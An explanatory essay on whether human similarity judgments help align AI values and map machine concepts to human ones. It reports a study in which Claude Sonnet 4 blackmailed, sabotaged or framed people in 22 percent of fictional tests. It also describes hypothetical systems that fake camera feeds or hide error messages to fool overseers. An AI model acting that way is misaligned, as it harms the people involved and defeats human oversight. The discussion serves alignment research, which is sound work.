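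Similarity between persona vectors, which are computed from a model's activations, had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the effects of training. For similarity between written descriptions of the values, the correlation was only 0.05. Comparing the text of responses that supported and opposed each value predicted these effects much better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as comparing persona vectors.

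A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. No symmetric measure could have scored above 0.89, because training on one value sometimes affects a second more than training on the second affects the first. Tversky found a similar asymmetry when people compared North Korea and China.

Similarity between persona vectors also predicted how firmly a model held to several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into its conversations a response that violated those values. Models were more likely to return to their values afterwards when the persona vectors for those values were more similar (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict this.

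Developers who want to know how a value will generalize should therefore look at what the model does when it applies the value, rather than at its written description. Human similarity ratings might still predict better than the descriptions did, because a text-embedding program compared the descriptions and nobody asked people which values were alike.

### Training on reasons

Developers can also try to change how a model generalizes by teaching it why some actions are better than others. In the cheese experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues, a reason given in earlier documents determined how a small model extended its preferences. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on more serious conduct. They put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone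 for a crime, and it did so in 22 percent of cases.

They first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant resisted the temptation, and the rate fell to 15 percent. They then generated new responses in which the assistant both resisted and discussed its ethical reasons, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

Another training set consisted of chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Although these chats looked nothing like the tests, training on them matched the results of training on 28 times as much text about situations resembling the tests. The model trained on the chats also did better in a broader assessment of misconduct. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misconduct rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped a final step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution.

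Training on chats about matters such as a user's copyright dispute improved conduct in a scenario where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer. These situations have little in common except the reasons that apply to them, which suggests that a model can extend values to cases with similar reasons as well as similar circumstances. De Font-Reaulx thinks people extend their values this way. However, the better responses may have differed in more than their reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their methods work. Surface features also had some influence. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

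This kind of generalization may not require explanations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including tests outside the training domains. Training with no health or science data still raised scores on health benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. The two companies used different models and tests, so their results do not show which method generalizes further.

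### Teaching a model human similarity

Neither company used similarity judgments to get these results. The most ambitious attempt to retrain models on human similarity judgments used pictures. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that vision models captured broad categories poorly. One model placed lizards close to certain plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

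The researchers began with 4.7 million choices in which 12,340 people picked the odd one out from sets of three photographs of objects. Collecting enough answers to retrain large models directly would be expensive, so the researchers adjusted one model to imitate the human answers. That model matched people's choices on 61.7 percent of new sets, close to the limit of about 67 percent for these photographs. The researchers then used it to label another 10 million sets and trained other models on those labels.

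They tested the models on new human judgments at three levels. The table shows how often the models picked the same odd one out as most people did.

| Type of triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three items from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two items from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

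Models could score above the level of human agreement because the scores measured agreement with the majority's choice, which individuals often do not share. One model grouped lizards with plants before training but placed them near other animals afterward.

The new similarities also improved accuracy on other tasks. When models had only one labelled example of each category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, which is a mild form of distribution shift. On photographs that models often misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

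These results strongly support the weak standard, but only for pictures, since none of the tests concerned values. People know far more about how animals resemble one another than about how uses of new machines resemble familiar wrongs. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that their models ignore the context of a comparison, and that judgments may differ systematically between individuals and cultures. Both limitations would matter more in the cases of the clerk and the patient than in comparing pictures of lizards.

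A cheaper method calculates similarity without asking people. Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity*, count two things as similar if one source is more likely to have produced both than two separate sources:

s(x, y) = P(x and y from the same source) / P(x and y from different sources)

Suppose half the coins in a drawer land heads 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent. The probability of two heads is 0.41 from one coin tossed twice and 0.25 from two coins picked separately. The similarity of two heads is the ratio of these probabilities, 0.41 / 0.25 = 1.64. For a head and a tail, in that order, the similarity is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. To apply the method to pictures, researchers replace the coins with a model of how the pictures arise and train a network to reproduce the resulting similarities.

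Marjieh and colleagues tried this with four-sided shapes. People make fewer mistakes finding an odd shape among squares than among irregular shapes, but monkeys do not. After training on generative similarity, a network's errors rose with irregularity, as people's do (a correlation of 0.88). A network trained only to name the shapes showed no reliable pattern. In another test, the method helped a network recognize geometric concepts it had not trained on, though less accurately than people. In a third, the method predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than two standard training methods did, at all three levels in the table above.

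Special training may not always be necessary, at least for shapes. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks with various designs and kinds of training can align well with human behaviour.

Generative similarity does not require a survey, but someone has to specify the source. For the four-sided shapes, the researchers listed features such as right angles and equal sides, and the formula then amounted to counting the features that differed between two shapes. To use it on the ward, developers would have to list features such as the seal and the contents, a step Goodman said similarity could not replace. Marjieh and colleagues did not test the method on values.

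### Whether capable models converge

If capable models come to judge similarity as people do anyway, developers will eventually have little need to teach them to. In AI safety, this hope is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed. It holds that many different learners will arrive at much the same high-level concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

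One study's main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. The researchers gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both kinds of model. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far larger collections. With 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5 percent of their nearest neighbours, compared with about 1 percent by chance. With 15 million items, they shared only 0.8 percent. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a vision model given a picture of a car may find another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption may find another caption about the same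 make, so the two matches are similar to the original in different respects. Two vision models, however, continued to agree on nearest neighbours as the collection grew.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores used to measure convergence rise just because models get bigger. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both problems, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how much similarity remained.

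After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and one standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and agreement on nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Models increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were. Koepke and colleagues think even this agreement is coarse, because the ten nearest neighbours among a thousand items mostly reflect broad categories.

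The dispute about overall similarity continues. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting a score for the best match between layers can itself remove the trend toward convergence, so the overall layouts may be converging after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ in what they compare, not only in the scale at which they compare it.

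*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming". That seems fair for broad categories, but the sealed letter requires finer distinctions. A model with the right broad categories would group opening, sorting and scanning as things people do with post, but the assistant would still have to decide whether scanning is more like opening or sorting. Predicting a verdict with a kernel also requires similarity scores, and distances are less consistent across models than neighbours are.

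### What things are like and what matters

Even complete agreement about which things are alike would not imply agreement about what matters. A burglar and a locksmith can agree about which locks are alike and use that knowledge for opposite purposes. Similarly, the square formed by the four acts on the ward was compatible with caring about the seal or about the contents. Shared concepts would still be useful, because a model that already distinguishes private contents from sealed paper needs fewer verdicts to learn which one people care about.

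*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also questions what the shared structure represents. Models could agree because they have all learned the same spurious correlation, and agreement alone would not reveal this.

The best evidence of convergence on values themselves comes from Liu and colleagues. They compared the similarities between persona vectors across models from two families, after two kinds of training, and found an average correlation of 0.84, so the models arranged values in much the same way. But knowing that honesty lies close to fairness does not settle how much either should count against loyalty. Both families also learned from human writing, so they may have copied the arrangement from people instead of finding it independently.

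In the Deep Value Benchmark, pairs of models gave the same answer 74 percent of the time. If each model had chosen the value-based option at random 30 percent of the time, they would have agreed on 58 percent of the questions. Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same developer, and in most cases of agreement, both followed the surface feature. If a hospital used a second company's model to check the care assistant's decisions, both could therefore make the same mistake.

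## Whether the problem of matching human and machine concepts remains

People who compare opening, sorting and scanning a letter work from a description in words. A robotic care assistant starts with camera images, readings from its own joints and whatever its network computes from them. Applying a judgment about scanning a patient's letter requires knowing which of the assistant's internal states correspond to that action. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an AI system's model of the world corresponds to the things people care about. Similarity judgments probably cannot solve it, because people base them on their own picture of a situation, which may be quite different from the system's.

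### A machine that makes diamonds

The standard illustration comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment. It describes a hypothetical machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately easy to specify, because diamond, unlike fairness, seems to have an exact definition: carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms.

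The programmers may still not know how the machine represents diamond. Suppose its model of the world is a huge program that accurately predicts what its webcam will show. The programmers can read the predictions because they know the webcam's format, but they can't find the number of diamonds anywhere in the program. If they tell the machine to maximize the diamonds that appear on the webcam, it can succeed by taking over the webcam and showing itself pictures of diamonds.

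Suppose the builders fix the machine's representation instead. They know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they build a machine that describes everything as atoms, with carbon as one basic type. To get it to make diamond, they tell it to maximize the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. Then its experiments turn up evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with some electrons, and would keep making diamonds. But this machine can consider only worlds made of basic atoms. Its best explanation is that it is in such a world, where a giant computer simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. It would then try to make diamond outside the simulation, and it is hard to guess what it would do to our universe in the attempt.

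*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to carry a goal over to a new model. If U scores every state in the old model and φ maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, then U(φ(x)) scores any state x of the new model. For the diamond machine, φ would map "nucleus with six protons" to "type 6". The method chooses φ by comparing the structure of the two models, and favours maps that make their predictions about sensory data similar. It works badly if two states produce the same sensory data but differ in value.

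Physics does not settle every choice in such a map. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so the machine has to decide whether it counts. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We can know exactly how a chimpanzee's brain differs from ours and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. The two rules about letters raised the same difficulty because the scanner separated two features that had always gone together.

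According to Arbital, the problem will probably arise long before any discovery of new physics, when a system merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned this into a problem about training. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's main part, a predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos they would rate highly. But some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos still look perfect.

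The predictor's internal computations presumably contain some trace of the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, another network that reads those computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

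At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's model that corresponds to the diamond and describes it in human terms. For example, if the model records what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

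| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | diamond | yes | yes |
| Diamond openly stolen | empty pedestal | no | no |
| Diamond gone, picture faked | diamond | no | yes |

People can confidently label the top two rows, and both reporters get them right. If the training data includes a faked picture that fools its labelers, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistake.

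### The relocation argument

Similarity judgments arguably shift the problem of matching human and machine concepts without solving it. They might seem to help because anyone who knows what happened will find a secret theft much more like an open theft than like a safe diamond.

1. People judge how alike two situations are from what they see or what someone tells them.
2. Situations that differ in something people care about can look the same to them.
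3. One measure of similarity could compare situations by how they look, and another by what is really the case. Where appearances are accurate, the two measures can give the same scores, so people's ratings fit both.
4. Where appearances mislead people, their ratings cannot favour the measure based on what is really the case.
5. The ratings therefore do not show which measure the system should use, and developers still have to find the real situation in the system's model.

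The kernel method shows how much depends on the choice. Give the safe diamond a verdict of +1 and the open theft a verdict of −1, and suppose people rate these two situations as 0.2 similar. As in the earlier letter example, the judged cases then get weights of +1.25 and −1.25. By appearance, "diamond gone, picture faked" has similarity 1 to the safe diamond and 0.2 to the open theft. The prediction is

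1 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 1.25 = +1

If the diamond's location is all that counts, the similarities are the other way round, and the prediction is

0.2 × 1.25 − 1 × 1.25 = −1

Both calculations use the same human rating of 0.2 and the same two verdicts.

A developer could tell people that the diamond is gone and the picture is fake, and they would then rate the situation correctly. But the system can use their rating only if it recognizes that its present situation fits that description, which is what the reporter was supposed to find out. A kernel compares whatever representations it receives, so the system will rate the theft as acceptable if the kernel receives the fake picture. Avoiding this requires an accurate description of the situation, and producing one is the hard part.

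A similar problem arises on the ward, where a sealed envelope on a patient's table looks the same whether or not the assistant has scanned the letter inside. If patients rate the assistant's work by looking at the table, they cannot tell an assistant that respects their privacy from one that reads everything.

The argument shows only that a system trained on similarity ratings could still go wrong. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, because they want methods that still work for systems far more capable than people. This test is close to the strong standard. On the weak standard, ratings could still prevent many mistakes.

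However, cases where the two measures disagree may not stay rare. A planner searches for the plan that scores highest, so if faking a picture is easier than stopping a robber, a planner that uses the appearance measure will tend to find plans that fake the picture.

### Categories that people lack

In the vault example, people have the right category, "diamond gone", and lack only the information to apply it. The problem changes if the system plans with categories that people don't have. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that makes long-term predictions about society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about models whose parts people would not even recognize as abstractions. Developers cannot collect similarity judgments about categories that people don't have, and judgments about familiar cases don't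 show where unfamiliar cases belong.

People can sometimes learn a machine's categories. The chess program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing only against itself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people lack, and reports that researchers taught some of them to four top grandmasters. Developers could give raters lessons like these before asking for similarity ratings. But chess positions are fully visible and winning is easy to define, and few people who rate a care assistant will be as patient as a grandmaster. The ratings would also depend on which examples the teacher chose.

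A better reply is that people need no opinion about an unfamiliar category if its effects are familiar. Suppose a plan releases tiny machines of a kind no one has imagined. If the machines make patients ill, de Font-Reaulx's method can use people's existing views on illness to infer that they would object to the machines. This inference works only if the system reports the illness accurately, even when the patients look healthy on camera, so the problem of the vault remains. The reply also does not help when the facts are clear but their importance is in doubt, as with carbon-14 and the chimpanzee.

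### Better-informed judges

If the problem is that people can be fooled, developers could try to make them harder to fool by adding cameras. This would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on people adding sensors faster than a system can find ways around them.

They also consider letting a person operate the vault, tamper with it deliberately and then label the result. Suppose people could discover 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. Unlike the direct translator, a reporter that copies the observer gives a wrong answer in training. But a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses, as a tireless person would, also passes. It fails only when an attack depends on something no person knows, such as an obscure physical effect in transistors.

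AI assistants could teach people about transistors, but Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than discovering an explanation people can follow. A program that explains why a protein folds as it does might require far more than one that only predicts the fold. In the extreme case, people could adopt the most accurate predictive model as their own and find that nothing in it corresponds to "diamond".

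Informing the people who rate similarity likewise rules out some measures but leaves others. Once raters know that certain pictures are fake, their ratings no longer fit a measure based on the picture alone, but they still fit one based on what a well-informed person would conclude. As with the rule-following sceptic, a new alternative is available after every answer. Here, though, each round of information makes the remaining failures harder to bring about, which is a gain even if the process never ends.

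### Modelling what the judge believes

Developers could also try to allow for people's mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. The evaluators sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it was holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can treat the reward as support for holding the ball. Likewise, people approve of a faked picture because they think the diamond is there, so their approval is evidence that they value the diamond.

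Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out how much this can recover, on the assumption that developers know exactly what people believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who sees the diamond on the screen thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is safe and a 10 percent chance that the picture is fake. That person's choices between videos depend only on the average

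0.9 × V(safe) + 0.1 × V(faked)

The average is 8 whether safe is worth 10 and faked is worth −10, or safe is worth 6 and faked is worth 26. A system that adopted the second pair of values would rather fake the picture than guard the diamond, and feedback on the videos would never reveal the mistake.

Lang and colleagues call the remaining freedom the ambiguity. Let G be the function that gives the true value of each sequence of events, and let B be the table of probabilities that people assign to each sequence after each observation. People's choices determine G up to a constant and any function G′ for which

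B · G′ = 0

where G′ must also be a sum of rewards for the individual states in a sequence. In the vault example, G′ subtracts 4 from the value of a safe diamond and adds 36 to the value of a faked one, and its average is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 36 = 0.

Sometimes the only such G′ is zero, and feedback then determines the values except for the constant. Lang and colleagues give an example in which an agent installs software and chooses how much detail to log. In another example, the agent can hide error messages, and a successful installation looks the same whether or not it hid them, so ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of these examples. The standard method found the best behaviour in none of them, and a learner that allowed for people's beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of those three successes to luck.

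Lang and Forré show that feedback can reveal people's values even if they misjudge some cases. They use the example of someone who evaluates computer code. Suppose she gives 2 points to a valid program because she missed its security flaw, and −3 points to an equally valid program whose flaw she notices. If developers know which flaw she noticed, they can infer that a flaw is worth −5 to her and correct the score of the program she misjudged. If she had never noticed any flaw, her scores would have been compatible with any value for flaws, even a large positive one. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that people have believed they saw.

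This weakens the relocation argument. People who have recognized even one open theft have shown what they think of a missing diamond, so feedback can establish that they care about the diamond rather than its picture. But developers also need a list of the features that matter, a record of what people believed about each one, and a way to detect those features in the system's model. Lang and Forré suggest building the list from the internal features of a large AI model, which would work if a simple linear map led from those features to human ones. Such a map would be a direct translator, so the method depends on a simple direct translator existing. Most of the remaining problem therefore concerns the machine's concepts.

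Developers usually don't know what people believe, but may be able to infer it from how people act. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is sometimes in a courtyard she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows every route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

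Suppose we watch Alice make three trips. On the first, the bakery is within easy reach, and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in the courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that people act on their beliefs and preferences 90 percent of the time.

| Hypothesis about Alice | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know about the building | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
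| Prefers the bakery, knows | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers fast food, knows | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |

If all four hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability that she prefers the bakery is 0.738 / 0.9, or 82 percent. An observer who considers only the two hypotheses in which she knows about the building would be 90 percent sure that she prefers fast food.

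Rane and colleagues found this pattern in simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers did not notice. In the hardest case, the program that inferred beliefs and preferences together identified the walker's favourite goal correctly, while the program that inferred only preferences chose the wrong goal with high confidence. Of 100 human participants, 70 percent got that case right, and 98 or 99 percent got each of the other three right.

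These results are good evidence that a system should infer people's concepts along with their values, as *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally. But the researchers supplied the candidate concepts (a walker either noticed the shortcuts or did not), and they acknowledge that real settings have countless more features. In the vault example, suggesting that people believe the video is much easier than saying which states of the predictor's model make that belief false.

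### Simplicity

Developers could also design the training to favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity might eliminate the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator needs only a way to translate between that model and the AI's.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model differs more from ours, while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, even "How many people are in the room?" could require a long translation. The two rules about letters raised the same difficulty for simplicity, because which rule was shorter depended on the language.

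They are more hopeful about a penalty on computing time, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But that helps only if the training questions are hard enough for the simulator to need much more time, and they don't know how to guarantee this.

A related idea is to penalize reporters that wait for the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is still uncertain. A reporter penalized for waiting can answer sooner by reporting what people will believe.

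These replies show that a preference for simple or fast reporters may not rule out the human simulator, but they don't show that the human simulator is the more likely result.

### Concepts that translate

The matching problem would be much smaller if people and machines were bound to arrive at the same concepts. The studies of convergence found that current models agree about broad categories but less about fine distinctions. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when agreement is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variables, whatever they are, determine hers.

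Suppose the observations come in two parts. Alice's variable has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the variable, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: either part is enough by itself to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can measure it from either one. Once we know the temperature, learning more about one portion doesn't help us predict anything about the other.

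Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' variables satisfy mediation, and prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's variable must carry all the information the two parts share, including whatever each part reveals about Alice's variable. It is necessary because Bob could choose either part of the observations as his variable, and Alice's would then have to be recoverable from that part alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, the results still hold approximately.

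This is a more precise reason for optimism than the fact that models often agree, and it also suggests where problems are likely. If several cameras each show whether the diamond is there, "diamond present" may satisfy both conditions. A perfect fake removes this redundancy, because no camera's picture then shows where the real diamond is. The theorem would still apply to "the cameras show a diamond", which is the wrong concept. Adding observations that a thief cannot control, such as the weight on the pedestal, could restore the guarantee.

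Privacy may be a hard case for the same reason. Every part of a gas carries evidence of its temperature, but a well-kept secret leaves little evidence of who has read it. The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the observations in question. But a system that people need help to supervise will probably predict some of those observations better than people do.

### Getting models to report what they represent

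In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year on matching human and machine concepts. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024, and experiments since then have given mixed results.

Some methods try to elicit what a model represents without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test designed to make its method fail. The researchers imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, but asked a model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing connects the model's concept of a good poem with the sun. Without human input, the method can find a concept that is prominent in the model, but it cannot identify which concept a person has in mind.

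The most prominent concept may also be the wrong one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that prompt a model and methods that train simple detectors on its activations. All of them did worse when the data contained a prominent feature other than truth. Combining several detectors or prompts helped with some of these features but did not solve the problem. The methods were also often overconfident on normative questions, which is a problem for using them to find values. What a person would say is likely to be a prominent feature in any model that has learned from human writing, so the human simulator is a realistic concern.

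*Spilling the Beans* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes training models to admit when an earlier answer was false, which also made them more honest in other situations. The researchers then used difficult questions on which a model consistently gave the same wrong answer, so its belief differed from the truth. When they trained it on admissions that matched the truth but contradicted its belief, most of the wider honesty disappeared. When the admissions matched its mistaken belief, much of that honesty returned.

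The result suggests that a model can learn something like "report what you represent" and apply it beyond the training examples, as a direct translator would. But the labels for this training are harder to supply, because developers need to know what the model believes, whereas to correct a model they need to know the truth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also distinguishes a true answer from an honest one, which gives the agent's own best guess, and warns that rewarding true answers need not produce honest agents. In the experiment, researchers could identify the model's beliefs by asking the same question repeatedly, but that would not work with a model that had learned to say what people expect.

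*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes another approach, in which developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, from poor to good, and then ask it in use to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. The model could then apply knowledge that no actual evaluator has. But an ideal evaluator is outside the range covered in training, and the training examples are consistent with both an evaluator who knows all the facts and one who is only as thorough as a person can be.

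### Where the information about values would come from

Suppose someone found an automatic method that solves the matching problem. Developers give it a predictor and a set of easy cases in which people have labelled the answers to questions about plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The method returns a reporter that is guaranteed never to give a false "yes" and to give a correct "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

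Developers could build on these guarantees by adding the new case to the easy set, finding another suitable predictor and running the method again. Every reporter's "yes" answers are correct, so their combined "yes" answers are correct too. If developers can always find another suitable predictor, the process stops only when it has covered every case.

Some of those cases would require people to revise their concepts. Suppose a reporter must say whether a dog is healthy after surgery by a robot, and one surgical plan would turn the dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use ordinary food. A mirrored diamond would be as good as before. The reporter can tell that mirroring matters for dogs and not for diamonds only if it has information about what we want from each. People labelled only plain facts,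 so it is puzzling where this information about their values came from.

One answer is that the information came from the guarantees. Repeating a procedure cannot create information that was not in the labels, the predictors or the assumptions, and "never wrong outside the easy set" is a very strong assumption. The labels don't determine the answer to the next case, so a reporter that must never be wrong has to refuse it unless something else settles the answer. With a more realistic guarantee, errors accumulate. If each new "yes" has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 of them are all right is about 37 percent. The puzzle is therefore a good reason to ask what any proposed method assumes, though it doesn't prove that automatic matching is impossible.

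Another answer is that the reporter can refuse to settle strange cases, and the system can choose plans that leave the diamond sitting in the vault in the ordinary way. That would be enough for many purposes, but the reporter still has to recognize which cases are strange. Moving or turning a dog does no harm, even though the resulting position may never have occurred in training, while mirroring the dog is fatal, even though it is also a simple geometric change.

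Human similarity judgments could supply some of the missing information, since people can say that a dog facing left is much like a dog facing right. But someone who knows nothing about mirror-image molecules would also say that a dog made of them is much like an ordinary dog.

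## What human similarity adds where it does not settle the answer

A chemist could correct that rating in one sentence, if someone knew to ask. Similarity ratings can make the problem of matching human and machine concepts easier to handle even if, as the relocation argument holds, they move the problem without solving it. A hospital can't write a rule for every device it will buy, but it could still benefit from an assistant that needs few answers to learn about a new device, or that stops and asks a good question before using one.

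### How many answers a new case takes

Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths calculated one possible saving in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They imagine a game between Alice and Bob, who both know the same n objects. Only Alice sees a new object, and she tells Bob where it belongs by answering triplet questions about it. If Bob sees the same similarities as Alice, she needs at least on the order of d log n answers, where d is the number of dimensions. If they disagree about a share ε of all triplets, some of her answers mislead him, as noise on a telephone line corrupts a message. The minimum then rises to the order of

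d log n / [1 + ε log ε + (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)]

With logarithms to base 2, the denominator is the amount of information, in bits, that one answer carries.

| Agreement on triplets | Bits per answer | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

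For 50 familiar acts in two dimensions, d log n is about 11. Ignoring a constant factor that the theory does not specify, a patient would need about 11 answers to show an assistant that fully shared her sense of similarity where scanning belongs. At 70 percent agreement she would need about 95, and at 60 percent nearly 400. Better agreement therefore reduces the number of answers she needs to give, even when agreement is far from perfect.

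A patient who has time for 11 questions about scanning could just say whether it is wrong. The saving matters only if the assistant can use the act's position to predict more than one verdict, as when Wynn and colleagues used one set of similarity ratings to predict several values.

The proof also treats disagreements as random. An assistant that compares acts by how they handle paper might agree with the patient on almost every triplet about ordinary post but disagree on most triplets that involve a scanner. Her answers about the scanner would then mislead it, even though their overall agreement was high.

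According to the formula, learning gets faster again as agreement falls further below 50 percent. If Bob knows that he disagrees with Alice on 90 percent of triplets, he can reverse every answer and learn as fast as someone who agrees with her on 90 percent. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shaped curve, in which learners with high or low alignment do better than those in the middle.

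### What happened with vision models

Researchers tested the prediction on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. On photographs that most such models misclassify, the five models most aligned with people averaged 60 percent accuracy, the five nearest the average alignment 10 percent, and the five least aligned 31 percent. Black-and-white sketches showed the same pattern, with 48, 27 and 38 percent respectively.

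This resembles the predicted curve but is not quite the same, because the theory puts the lowest point at 50 percent agreement, whereas the statistical test used each model's distance from the average alignment of all the models, which need not be 50 percent. The results also depended on the type of picture. Alignment predicted about 20 percent of the variation in how well models learned categories of everyday photographs from one example each, but less for pictures of clothing and less still for handwritten digits.

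Retraining models tests cause and effect better than comparing existing ones. When Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained models on human similarity judgments, the models usually got better at learning from single examples. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares nine of these retrained models with their originals and finds that the retrained versions predicted 58 percent of people's triplet choices, up from 48 percent for the originals.

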